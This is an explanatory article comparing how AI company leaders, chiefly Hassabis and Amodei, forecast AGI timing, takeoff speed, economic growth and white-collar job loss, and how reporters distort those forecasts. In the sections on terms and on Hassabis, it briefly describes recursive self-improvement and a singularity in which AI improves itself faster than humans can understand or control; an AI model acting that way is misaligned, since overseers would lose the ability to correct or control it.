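# AI company leaders' differing predictions of how disruptive advanced AI will be

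## The six leaders and what they are forecasting

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Nvidia sells most of the chips those systems run on. The leaders of these companies have made conflicting public forecasts about how advanced AI will affect work and society. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a change ten times as big as the industrial revolution and ten times as fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expect AI to take over much office work within a few years. Sam Altman of OpenAI long held that people would find the change manageable. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta describe AI as a tool that will leave people with more to do.

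Part of this conflict is real. Part of it comes from six people using the same few words for different things.

### The six people

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He still held that role when he spoke at an Amazon conference that Moore (2026) covered in *The rate of change has really been astonishing* on 1 December. He left a computer science degree at Stanford to start a company, later ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, so he came to AI as an entrepreneur and investor.

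Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He trained in physics and neuroscience before moving into AI research, and left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021.

Demis Hassabis, another neuroscientist by training, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

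Mustafa Suleyman is chief executive of Microsoft AI. Microsoft set up the division in March 2024, when it hired him from Inflection, his second AI company, according to Neowin. He has no technical degree. He dropped out of philosophy and theology at Oxford and worked in charity and public policy before DeepMind.

Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since he started it as Facebook in 2004, while studying at Harvard. He is a programmer who has hired AI researchers but has never been one. The best known of them, Yann LeCun, left in November 2025, partly because he thought Meta was betting on the wrong kind of AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

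Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, told the US Senate Banking Committee in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* on 3 December 2026 that he had studied electrical engineering and had co-founded the company 33 years earlier. He came to AI through hardware, because the chips Nvidia designed for video-game graphics turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

The jobs of three of the six leaders changed or lapsed during 2026, so reports from different months give them different titles. Google announced Hassabis's move on 5 August. In messages to staff published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained that Hassabis was handing over daily operations of Google DeepMind to have time for "the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai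 and does not have the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Some journalists now call him the chief of Google DeepMind, which describes his job but is not his title. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had been running the lab day to day all along. Hassabis made most of his well-known forecasts as chief executive.

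In March, Nadella and Suleyman told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026) that another executive would take charge of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so that Suleyman could concentrate on building models. Abhijith M B still described him as Microsoft's AI chief in *Really, really nervous* (2026) in late November.

Huang was out of his post for twelve days that month, in a scandal related to national security. Tian (2026) wrote in Fortune that the board ousted him for a "lack of candor", but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'I can't wait to get back to work'* that he resigned. The board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump pressed for it, as Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

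### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Everyone in the debate would roughly accept that definition, but they differ on what a system must do to meet it. Hassabis sets a high bar. Kahn quotes him asking for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, so a system that proves other people's conjectures but cannot think of a good one would fail. He has also said that he counts working robots as part of AGI. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, gave a working definition for the Forum's expert council on AGI that requires only human-like performance on cognitive tasks across a range of digital settings. It doesn't require robots or the abilities of the greatest scientists. A system could meet Larsen's definition years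 before it met Hassabis's, so two people using these definitions could give AGI dates years apart while agreeing on every fact about the technology.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means systems that are better than top experts in most fields and that run in millions of copies at once. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition sets a very high bar in most fields, whereas Hassabis's definition of AGI covers all of them. A model that outdid Nobel laureates in biology and mathematics but was hopeless at some ordinary human skill might count as powerful AI, but it would not be AGI in Hassabis's sense. Because Amodei's definition includes the number of copies, it covers how much work the systems could do as well as how clever each one is.

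Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, but the word is used loosely. Kahn defines it as AI smarter than all humans combined, which is much more demanding. Microsoft also uses it as the name of a programme. In his March message, Suleyman describes a mission to create superintelligence, and the specifics he lists are models tuned for business customers and lower costs of running AI. A company announcement that mentions superintelligence may therefore be referring to next year's products.

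Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is called fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years or decades. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could make takeoff fast because each improvement may speed up the next.

AI executives often call this "closing the loop", a phrase that can mislead because it has two meanings. Larsen explained it to the Forum's podcast audience as an AI system that acts, looks at the result and adjusts. That describes any competent software agent, and this kind of loop already exists in ordinary products. In the discussion Larsen was introducing, Amodei and Hassabis meant models good enough at coding and AI research to build their own successors. One of the main open questions between the forecasters is whether this second loop will close without people in it.

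Diffusion, finally, is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, which can lag far behind its invention. Kahn cites an estimate by the consulting firm Cognizant that the AI available in January 2026 could already unlock about $4.5 trillion of US labour productivity if businesses put it to use. Cognizant sells help with doing that, so the figure deserves some suspicion. But its chief executive also observed that most firms had not yet done the hard work of reorganising themselves or retraining their staff, and this observation does not depend on the figure.

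### Four quantities in one forecast

With those terms in hand, a claim about how disruptive AI will be turns out to concern one or more of four quantities:

1. The date at which AI reaches some level of ability, such as AGI or powerful AI.
2. The speed at which ability grows from there, which is the question of takeoff.
3. The speed at which society changes in response. Diffusion belongs here, and so does the time that workers need to find new jobs and governments need to pass laws.
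4. The size of the change once it has happened, and who bears its cost.

An answer to one of these implies very little about the others. Someone can expect AGI in two years and still think hospitals, courts and schools will take twenty to absorb it. Someone else can expect a change on the scale of industrialisation but very little unemployment along the way, provided it comes slowly enough for people to move between jobs. The fourth quantity has two parts that can easily diverge, since an economy can grow enormously while a particular group, such as recent graduates, does badly.

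The leaders' differing forecasts were clearest in public in January 2026, when Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in a session titled "The Day After AGI". Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated, as she had when they last appeared together, in Paris the year before. She began by reading them their old forecasts.

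Amodei had said in Paris that a model able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, would exist by 2026 or 2027. He thought this would not prove "that far off", and later in the session he put AI that beats humans at everything one to two years away, maybe a little longer. Hassabis had given even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. He kept to that, and described his own timeline as five to ten years. On the first quantity, then, the two men were several years apart, and some of that gap may come from their different bars. (Hassabis has since sounded more impatient. By August he was telling his staff that AGI felt "close at hand".)

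Hassabis's timeline was more moderate than Amodei's, but the two hardly differed on the size of the change. Amodei said that AI was going to be "incredibly powerful", that he and Hassabis agreed on this, and that the only question was when. Asked whether AI might turn out to be a normal technology in which latecomers can catch up, Hassabis said he definitely did not think so. He said life after AGI would be "uncharted territory" for the economy, and he worried even more about where people would find meaning and purpose once their jobs no longer provided them.

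Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of his warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as law, finance and software, could disappear within one to five years. He stood by it, but noticed that it did not seem to fit his prediction that AI may be better than people at everything in one or two years. He explained the difference as a lag, because labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and their descendants into offices. He was separating the first quantity from the third. He fears that AI's abilities will compound until they overwhelm labour markets' capacity to adapt.

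Hassabis expected the next five years or so to follow the familiar pattern, with some jobs disrupted and new, perhaps better, ones appearing. He saw the first signs of slower hiring for junior posts and internships, but thought students who became very good with AI tools could more than make up for it. Amodei suggested that he and Hassabis might be saying the same thing once their different timelines were taken into account, although their forecasts sound directly contradictory.

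He is at least half right. Most of the next five years fall before AGI on Hassabis's dates and after it on Amodei's, so their five-year forecasts describe different stages of the technology, and neither man was disputing what the other said about a given stage. But they still disagree to some extent. Amodei expects the trouble to begin while AI is still improving towards AGI, and he was already looking ahead to a time when Anthropic would need fewer junior and then fewer mid-level staff. Hassabis's remark about students implies that, for a few years, better tools can make beginners more valuable.

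Both men more or less agreed that the second loop described above accounts for the gap between their dates. Amodei argued that models would soon do most or all of a software engineer's work and then speed up the development of their successors, though he granted that AI cannot speed up some parts of the process, such as chip manufacture and training time. Hassabis thought the loop could well close in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check an answer quickly. He was less sure about natural science, where somebody may have to run an experiment. Asked what to watch over the coming year, Amodei named AI systems building AI systems, and Hassabis agreed.

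A leader may also forecast something he does not want. Amodei and Hassabis both said on that stage that they would prefer the slower timeline. Amodei told Hassabis that he wished he had five to ten years, but argued that foreign rivals, especially China, made it impossible simply to slow down.

### Where to take the forecasts from

Most people learn of these forecasts from news reports, and reporters often drop the qualifiers. Kahn's account of Davos in Fortune has Amodei saying that 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. In the session with Hassabis, Amodei endorsed the claim that half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs *could* disappear. Kahn does not give the occasion, so Amodei may have put it more loosely elsewhere in Davos that week. But leaving out "entry-level" makes the forecast much larger. If one white-collar job in five were entry-level, half of those would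 be a tenth of all white-collar jobs, and the forecast in Fortune would be five times as large.

According to the same report, Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. On stage with Hassabis, he said that "we might be" six to twelve months from models doing "most, maybe all" of that work, and he described engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code but still edit what the model writes. His forecast is about the tasks engineers do, not whether they will keep their jobs.

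Profiles of the leaders are even further removed from their forecasts. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) casts Amodei as a survivalist, Altman as a seller and Hassabis as a scientist, and says he is condensing the journalist Kevin Roose's book and interviews. Such sketches may help explain the leaders' motives, but they don't show what any of them predicted or when they expected it to happen.

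Transcripts are much better, but they need careful reading. Speech-recognition software produced the Forum's transcript of the Davos session, and the Forum warns that it may contain errors. At one point the transcript has Amodei saying that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in three years, but the figures that follow run from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, a hundredfold increase in two years. Whether the mistake was his or the software's, quoting that sentence alone would badly understate what he meant. Quotations can also be credited to the wrong speaker. The phrase about entry-level jobs was Minton Beddoes's summary, which Amodei accepted, so it would be wrong to attribute the wording to Amodei.

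Forecasts in essays are the least likely to be misread, because the forecaster chose the words and had room to state the conditions. Amodei and Altman have both published long essays. Huang mostly forecasts in interviews and on stage, so it helps to look up the question he was answering.

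## Hassabis: ten times the industrial revolution, ten times faster

Hassabis repeated his best-known forecast in interviews for almost a year before he put it in an essay. In an early version, from August 2025, he told the Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (2025). He was explaining why he is only a cautious optimist. He argued that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, have adapted to modern life and will probably adapt to AI too if they have enough time. He worried that they might not, and gave the comparison with the industrial revolution as his reason.

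Hassabis used the comparison again at Davos in January 2026, in a Bloomberg interview but not in his session with Amodei. The best available account of the interview is a third-party summary, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). In April he explained the comparison of speed on the podcast 20VC, saying AGI would unfold "over a decade instead of a century". The Decoder covered the remark in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. At Stanford in May, according to a transcript McDowell (2026) published the following month, he multiplied the two tens together and said that even a hundred was probably too low. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, he went back to two separate tens.

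| Occasion | Size and speed | When he expected AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian, August 2025 | "10 times bigger", "maybe 10 times faster" | In five to ten years |
| Davos, January 2026 | Ten times bigger and ten times faster | Even odds by 2030 |
| 20VC, April 2026 | "10 times the Industrial Revolution at 10 times the speed" | "Very good chance" within five years |
| Stanford, May 2026 | The same, multiplied to "a hundred X" | 2030, give or take a year |
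| Essay, July 2026 | "perhaps 10x", at "10x the speed" | "Probably only a few short years" away |

Hassabis still gives both figures as ten. He used to hedge the speed and now hedges the size, though he may not have meant anything by the change.

Hassabis's predicted date for AGI has moved closer. In August 2025, PC Gamer quoted him as predicting AGI in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035, and the Stanford range was 2029 to 2031. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that he now expected AGI in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, relays that profile and warns that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain. It looks like a few years at most. Hassabis told 20VC in April that his view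 had hardly changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take about twenty years.

### What the two tens could measure

Hassabis has never specified what will be ten times bigger. Income per head is the obvious candidate, because economic historians have estimated it for Britain across the whole period. Estimates of its growth vary and depend on which hundred years one picks, but a rough doubling over the century of industrialisation is a reasonable round number, equivalent to only about 0.7% a year.

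His formula could then mean at least three things for a country where the average income is $50,000 today:

| Reading | Average income after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same doubling, in a tenth of the time | $100,000 | About 7% |
| A gain ten times as large (1,000% instead of 100%) | $550,000 | About 27% |
| Ten doublings instead of one | About $51 million | 100% |

The first reading has precedents. China grew at about that rate for decades, but by catching up with technology that richer countries already had. No country at the technological frontier has sustained anything close to it. This reading also leaves out half of Hassabis's formula, because it makes the change ten times faster than the industrial revolution but no bigger.

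The second reading is the most natural. It implies growth of 27% a year, which would double the economy about every three years, and no large economy has ever sustained a rate close to that. Hassabis probably doesn't intend the third reading, which is hard to picture because it isn't clear what an average income of $51 million would buy.

The implied growth rate depends far less on how much British incomes rose over the century than on which of the three readings Hassabis meant, which only he can settle. Under the second reading, a 75% rise in incomes implies growth of about 24% a year, and a 150% rise implies about 32%.

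Hassabis predicted a change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, taking a decade instead of a century. Two accounts wrongly turn this into a hundredfold difference in size or speed. Stellar Moments puts "100x the Industrial Revolution" above its summary of the Davos interview, and 金融界's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯称AGI影响为工业革命10倍* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese financial site, describes an age of upheaval at a hundred times the speed.

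Multiplying the size by the speed to get "100x" can only describe a pace, meaning how much changes per year, and the figure is imprecise without a unit. On the second reading, the pace is a hundred times that of industrialisation if measured in dollars gained per year from the same starting income. If measured as a growth rate, the pace over the same ten years is about 39 times that of industrialisation (27% against 0.7%).

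### Why the date is later than Amodei's

Hassabis makes the largest claim of the six leaders about the size of the change, but at Davos he predicted that AGI would take several years longer than Amodei predicted for his own version of it. Hassabis's high standard for AGI explains much of both predictions. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 and must then arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That standard would take longer to meet, but a machine that met it could do the best work of a great physicist, so it would probably change far more than a very good office assistant would.

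On 20VC, Hassabis listed what AI still lacked, starting with continual learning (Versolexis has an automatic transcript). A model learns during months of training and then largely stops, whereas a person keeps learning from each day's work. Hassabis, whose doctoral research was on memory and imagination, pointed out that the brain replays the day's memories during sleep and integrates some of them with what it already knows. He suspects AI needs something similar.

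Memory was a related gap. Current systems make up for this by processing a very long stretch of text at once, which he called "kind of a bit brute force". They were also poor at planning over long periods, such as breaking a years-long goal into stages.

Consistency may matter most for jobs. Hassabis calls today's models "jagged intelligences" because they do brilliantly on a question in one form and fail at something elementary when the wording changes. At Davos he argued that an agent that is good at 95% of a task still needs a person to watch over it, since nobody knows in advance which 5% will go wrong. He therefore thought Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs would take "a lot longer" than five years to come true, according to Stellar Moments. The two men disagreed less sharply on stage together that week.

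He doesn't think these gaps mean the field is on the wrong track. He told 20VC that making models bigger still brought substantial returns, though smaller than at first, and he expects today's kind of model to be a central part of any AGI. He put the odds that AGI needs further breakthroughs at about even, and guessed in January that it would need fewer than five. He hasn't connected this with his even odds of AGI by 2030, but the two estimates are reasonably consistent, since 2030 looks comfortable if known methods suffice, and otherwise the date depends on when somebody has the missing ideas.

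Hassabis also calls AI overhyped, but only in the near term. He told 20VC that expectations for the next year were too high, but that people still greatly underrated what would happen over about ten years.

It also helps explain a phrase that seemed to contradict his earlier caution. In January he had called Elon Musk's talk of the singularity "very premature". In May he closed Google's developer conference by predicting that people would look back and see they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually refers to runaway self-improvement. Larsen, on the World Economic Forum podcast, defined it as the point when AI systems can improve themselves faster than humans can understand or control. When Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked Hassabis what he had meant, he defined it more loosely as the new era that begins around the arrival of AGI, and stressed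 that the foothills are only the beginning.

Still, his mood had changed in those four months. He told Levin that AI agents had become really useful that year and that several things had come sooner than he expected.

### Abundance, and a century's adjustment in a decade

Hassabis expects the greatest benefits to come through science, and he treats AlphaFold as the model. Biologists had determined about 150,000 protein structures in fifty years of laboratory work. AlphaFold predicted about 200 million, and DeepMind put them online for free. He hopes that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, will cut the design of a new medicine from years to months. He also hopes for fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. If energy becomes cheap enough, he argues, resources will no longer limit what people can do, and the economy will become "post-scarcity".

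He has been less consistent about when this will start. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that an era of "maximum human flourishing", with travel to the stars, would begin in 2030. By February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a decade of shakeout and adaptation first. At Stanford, he gave a timeline of ten, twenty or thirty years for using the resources of the solar system.

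Most of the harm comes from the speed. Hassabis told 20VC that he had been reading a lot about the industrial revolution, which brought modern medicine but also a "huge amount of upheaval", and that he would like people to handle the downsides better this time. Over a century, a trade can shrink mainly because young people stop entering it, but over a decade, many of the people already in it have to leave. The faster change would be much harder on workers even if the same number of jobs disappeared and reappeared.

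He expects new jobs to replace the old ones for a while, as he did at Davos. He told the Stanford students that they would be "super powered" for at least the next ten years if they used the tools well, perhaps in small firms of their own. He said he could not see further than that.

He is much vaguer about who will get the money. He has suggested that pension funds could buy shares in all the big AI companies, or that every country could set up a sovereign wealth fund to do so, and that governments could share out the gains partly by providing infrastructure. At Stanford he said that a world without scarcity must need a new economic system, because people designed all the existing ones for scarcity. He did not describe the new system, but he called for another economist like Keynes, and for philosophers to take up his worry about purpose.

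The July essay doesn't fill this gap. Hassabis compares AGI to electricity and fire, gives the formula one sentence, and spends most of the rest proposing a US standards body modelled on the industry-funded regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would show the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, so that experts could test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

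Near the end, Hassabis briefly raises economic questions that he says technologists should not answer alone. His concrete plan therefore addresses a different danger from the one in his formula. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon does not help a bookkeeper who has lost their job. Only the body's power to coordinate a slowdown would help with both dangers, because it would give everyone more time.

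### Is it more than a slogan?

Hassabis's prediction is hard to disprove because he gives no unit of measurement and no starting date. If incomes in rich countries were growing by 3% a year in 2035, he could reply that the decade of change had only just begun, or that he hadn't been predicting income growth.

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that economists are "pretty skeptical" and ask him where AI shows up in GDP. He said his answer is that this is ten times the industrial revolution, so they should start planning, which repeats his forecast without giving the evidence they asked for.

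AlphaFold shows how much the missing unit matters. It increased the number of protein structures that a biologist can look up more than a thousandfold, although most of the new ones are predictions that no laboratory has confirmed. Medicine has not become a thousand times better, so measuring progress by patients cured would give a very different multiple from measuring it by the number of structures.

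The best defence of the formula is that Hassabis uses it to get people to prepare, and rough numbers are enough for that. He introduces it with "I sometimes quantify", which suggests he means it as a rule of thumb. Even the mildest reading, 7% growth, would be faster than any rich country has experienced, and schools, courts and tax systems would have ten years to make adjustments that once took a hundred.

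GDP would also miss part of the change Hassabis has in mind. He points out that about 40% of children died before the industrial revolution, and income statistics don't properly capture the fall in child mortality since then. A free protein database barely registers in GDP either. According to 金融界, more than 200 people, including 15 Nobel laureates, also compared AI to the industrial revolution in a warning they signed, published the same day as his essay. It said AI would change the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and in far less time.

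This defence works for the warning, but it relies almost entirely on the claim that the change will be ten times faster. If AI brought a change only as big as industrialisation, but within a decade, the case for planning now would be nearly as strong. However, Hassabis's own best example is poor support for the claim about speed.

He told 20VC that a complete system for designing drugs was five to ten years off. Clinical trials would still take years after that. Regulators would want to see a few dozen AI-designed drugs go through the whole process before they trusted the predictions enough to drop some steps, which he thought might take another ten years. On those figures, the full speed-up in medicine, the field he has thought about most, would arrive in fifteen to twenty years. AGI might shorten that, but only if it sped up the trials and approvals as well as the science.

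## Amodei and Suleyman: office work automated within a few years

Amodei and Suleyman both expect AI to take over much office work soon. Amodei's best-known forecast covers entry-level jobs through about 2030. Suleyman gave a much shorter timeline, 12 to 18 months from February 2026, but later explained that he meant tasks rather than whole jobs. A company can automate most of the tasks in a job and still need somebody to do the rest.

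### What Amodei predicts

Amodei's predictions about science and jobs both depend on powerful AI arriving within a few years. In his 26 January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a "decent chance" of it arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, though he allowed that it could be considerably further off.

Amodei repeated a definition from 2024 that is more specific than his phrase about a country of geniuses. He described a system that works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, using a keyboard, a mouse, video and the internet. It takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This roughly describes an extraordinarily good remote worker, which helps explain why his forecast starts with office jobs.

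Amodei's main evidence is scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better at nearly every measured cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this. Three years before the essay, he writes, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to it. He grants that the trend could stop. *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which Axios published the same day as the essay, overstated his confidence. It described his "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, though he had given this only a decent chance.

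Amodei made his forecast for science earlier, in the optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which is about ten times the normal speed and the same multiple that Hassabis uses. He also suggested that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period. After ten years at those rates, it would be between 2.6 and 6.2 times as large. The most natural reading of Hassabis's formula implies growth of 27% a year, so Amodei's growth forecast is lower, despite his more alarming reputation.

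Amodei expects physical limits to slow things down. His 2024 definition already allowed that powerful AI might have to wait for the outside world to respond, and faster thinking does not make a cell culture grow faster. Institutions are the other bottleneck. In June 2026, Amodei estimated in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulatory systems. His forecast could therefore come true in laboratories well before it made much difference in hospitals, because a drug that AI designed on the first day of his 5 to 10 years would reach patients near the end of that period or after it.

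Hassabis sees the same obstacle. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence from computer models they would accept in place of some animal tests, dose trials and control-group patients. He also points out that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials, because a big difference can be detected with fewer people.

When Amodei first warned in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, he also expected unemployment to reach 10–20%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a report on his June essay.

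These two figures are only roughly consistent. If half of all jobs are white-collar and one in five of those is entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would remove 5% of all jobs. If nobody who lost one found other work, US unemployment would rise from about 4% to about 9%, just short of the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching 20%, the top of his range, would take more than three times as many job losses, so AI would also have to displace many experienced workers or set off a recession.

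Amodei's choice of verb also varies. In the January essay he recalls predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and a few pages later he restates the prediction as half of them being "disrupted". A disrupted job may still exist with different duties, so the unemployment figure makes sense only if he means displaced.

### Why workers might not recover this time

Economists have a standard answer to forecasts like this one. Machines have been destroying jobs for two centuries, and people have always found others. Amodei agrees that this is what happened, and he begins his argument with farming:

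1. Machines make parts of the job easier. A farmer with a better plough produces more and earns more.
2. Machines take over whole parts of the job, such as threshing. The farmer does less and less of the work, but each hour of what remains produces more. Even when machines do 90% of it, farmers can do ten times as much of the last tenth. Demand for them may hold up or even grow, which is the Jevons effect.
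3. Machines do nearly everything. Farm employment collapses, and people move to factories and later to offices.

About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few percent do now. Amodei accepts that the amount of work was never fixed, although critics had accused him of assuming it was. He thinks workers displaced by AI might find other work, as farm workers did, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it", for four reasons.

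The first is speed. In two years, AI models went from barely being able to finish a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. People need time to learn a changed job and more time to find a new one. Amodei writes that this speed makes the transition unusually painful but doesn't show that employment would never recover.

The breadth of AI's abilities is a stronger reason to think job losses could last. Farm workers replaced by threshing machines could move to factories because those machines couldn't do factory work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, and a graduate shut out of one field could once have tried the other two, but AI is arriving in all three at the same time. It would also be good at many of the new jobs that usually appear when old ones disappear. Amodei calls AI a "general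 labor substitute for humans", whereas earlier machines replaced people only in particular jobs.

He also worries that AI is matching people of higher and higher ability. In programming it went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. Retraining can give people new skills but can't do much about general intellectual ability, so he fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. This worry doesn't fit well with his main forecast, because first-year lawyers and consultants are mostly very able people who lack experience, and they would be some of the last to fall into that underclass.

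His last reason is that AI companies keep closing the gaps in what their models can do. People have often kept their jobs because machines left part of the work to them. If a machine makes widgets but someone still has to load the raw material, which takes 1% of the old effort, the same workforce can make a hundred times as many widgets. AI developers, however, look for tasks their model does badly, collect examples of them, and train the next model on those examples. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people took this for a permanent weakness, but it soon disappeared.

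Amodei then answers several objections. He accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but thinks start-ups could speed them up or take their customers. He doubts that manual work will stay safe from automation for long, since powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, but notes that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist.

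One objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing costs $2, and in that hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or handle 10 difficult phone calls, while a person can write one report or handle one call. The AI gives up 100 reports for each call it handles and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave the calls to the person. But the AI could handle each call for 20 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that, so the person would have a job but earn at most 20 cents an hour.

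Amodei says that wages could be very low even where people still had something to offer, and that the small costs of dealing with a person might wipe out the gain. His reply holds if computing is cheap. But if chips were so scarce that the same hour cost $200, the person could earn $20.

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is modest compared with his long-term expectation that AI "will be able to do everything". In a footnote, he estimates that a single AI company might take in $3 trillion a year. He starts with total world wages of about $60 trillion, then assumes that AI does the work for a fifth of what people cost and that one company has a quarter of the market. The estimate works only if AI can compete for practically all work.

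### The weakest step

This argument depends most on Amodei's claim about gaps, which is also its least supported part. In his own account of farming, workers do well while machines handle 90% of the job, and the trouble comes when machines take over the last 10%. For jobs in general to disappear, then, AI would have to do nearly all of each job in many occupations at once; being very good at office work would not be enough.

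Extra fingers are easier to fix than many failures in office work, because anyone can see the mistake and a developer can collect as many pictures of hands as the next model needs. It is much harder to collect examples of a client leaving out an important fact, or of the moment when a junior accountant should have asked a partner for help. Some of these failures come to light only years later, in court. Someone also has to be accountable for the work, which depends on the law and customers' trust as much as on the model. Amodei himself points out in a footnote that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job.

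Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, raised a similar objection in July 2026. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, Lichtenberg reported in Fortune (*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities, which mean that it cannot fully replace any single job and that people still have to check and correct its complex work, according to 中财网's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026). He expected no noticeable rise in overall unemployment for at least another year.

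Fortune's headline overstates the disagreement between Amodei and McCrory, which is over whether the gaps will last. Amodei had already agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and a calm year up to mid-2027 is compatible with a forecast that runs to 2030. McCrory accepted that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI were having trouble getting hired, though he attributed this to ordinary adjustment. He also conceded that the long run would be uncertain if AI began to improve itself.

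The forecast about entry-level jobs could be right even if McCrory is right about the gaps. If a senior lawyer has to check everything the AI drafts, the firm still needs that lawyer, but the AI may well have replaced the two juniors who used to do the drafting. The remaining work goes to people experienced enough to spot mistakes. McCrory also observed that people with more expertise get better results from AI, which would favour senior staff too. A profession could lose half its beginners and keep nearly everyone else, at least until its senior staff began to retire without trained replacements.

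Amodei's larger claim, that job losses may be lasting and general, depends on the gaps closing, but his smaller and more famous claim requires only that beginners can't fill the gaps that remain.

### A retreat or a change of emphasis?

The Jevons effect had been part of Amodei's argument since January 2026, as the second stage of the farming story. He expected it to protect workers for a while, but not once machines could do nearly everything. Many people nevertheless thought he was softening his view when he invoked it in May. A month later, Mousicos (2026) wrote in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'* that many of the industry's leaders were reversing their predictions.

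*Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June and has a different tone. Amodei calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous", wants to do everything possible to prevent it, and says he is not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He says that Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with the staff they have, and he looks forward to one-person companies worth a billion dollars. But he still sees a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everybody's efforts, and thinks such loss may be intrinsic to a technology that copies human cognition so broadly.

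The "decent possibility" he described in June sounds less confident than his January statement that he would bet "pretty strongly" against the usual recovery. He has never put a number on the chance of lasting loss, so only the wording can be compared. But the January bet was against things going roughly as they did in farming, so a much slower and more painful recovery would also have proved him right. The June phrase covers only the worse outcome, in which demand for labour stays down. He could consistently hold both views. In a footnote, he refers readers to the January essay for his reasoning and adds that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons effect and comparative advantage.

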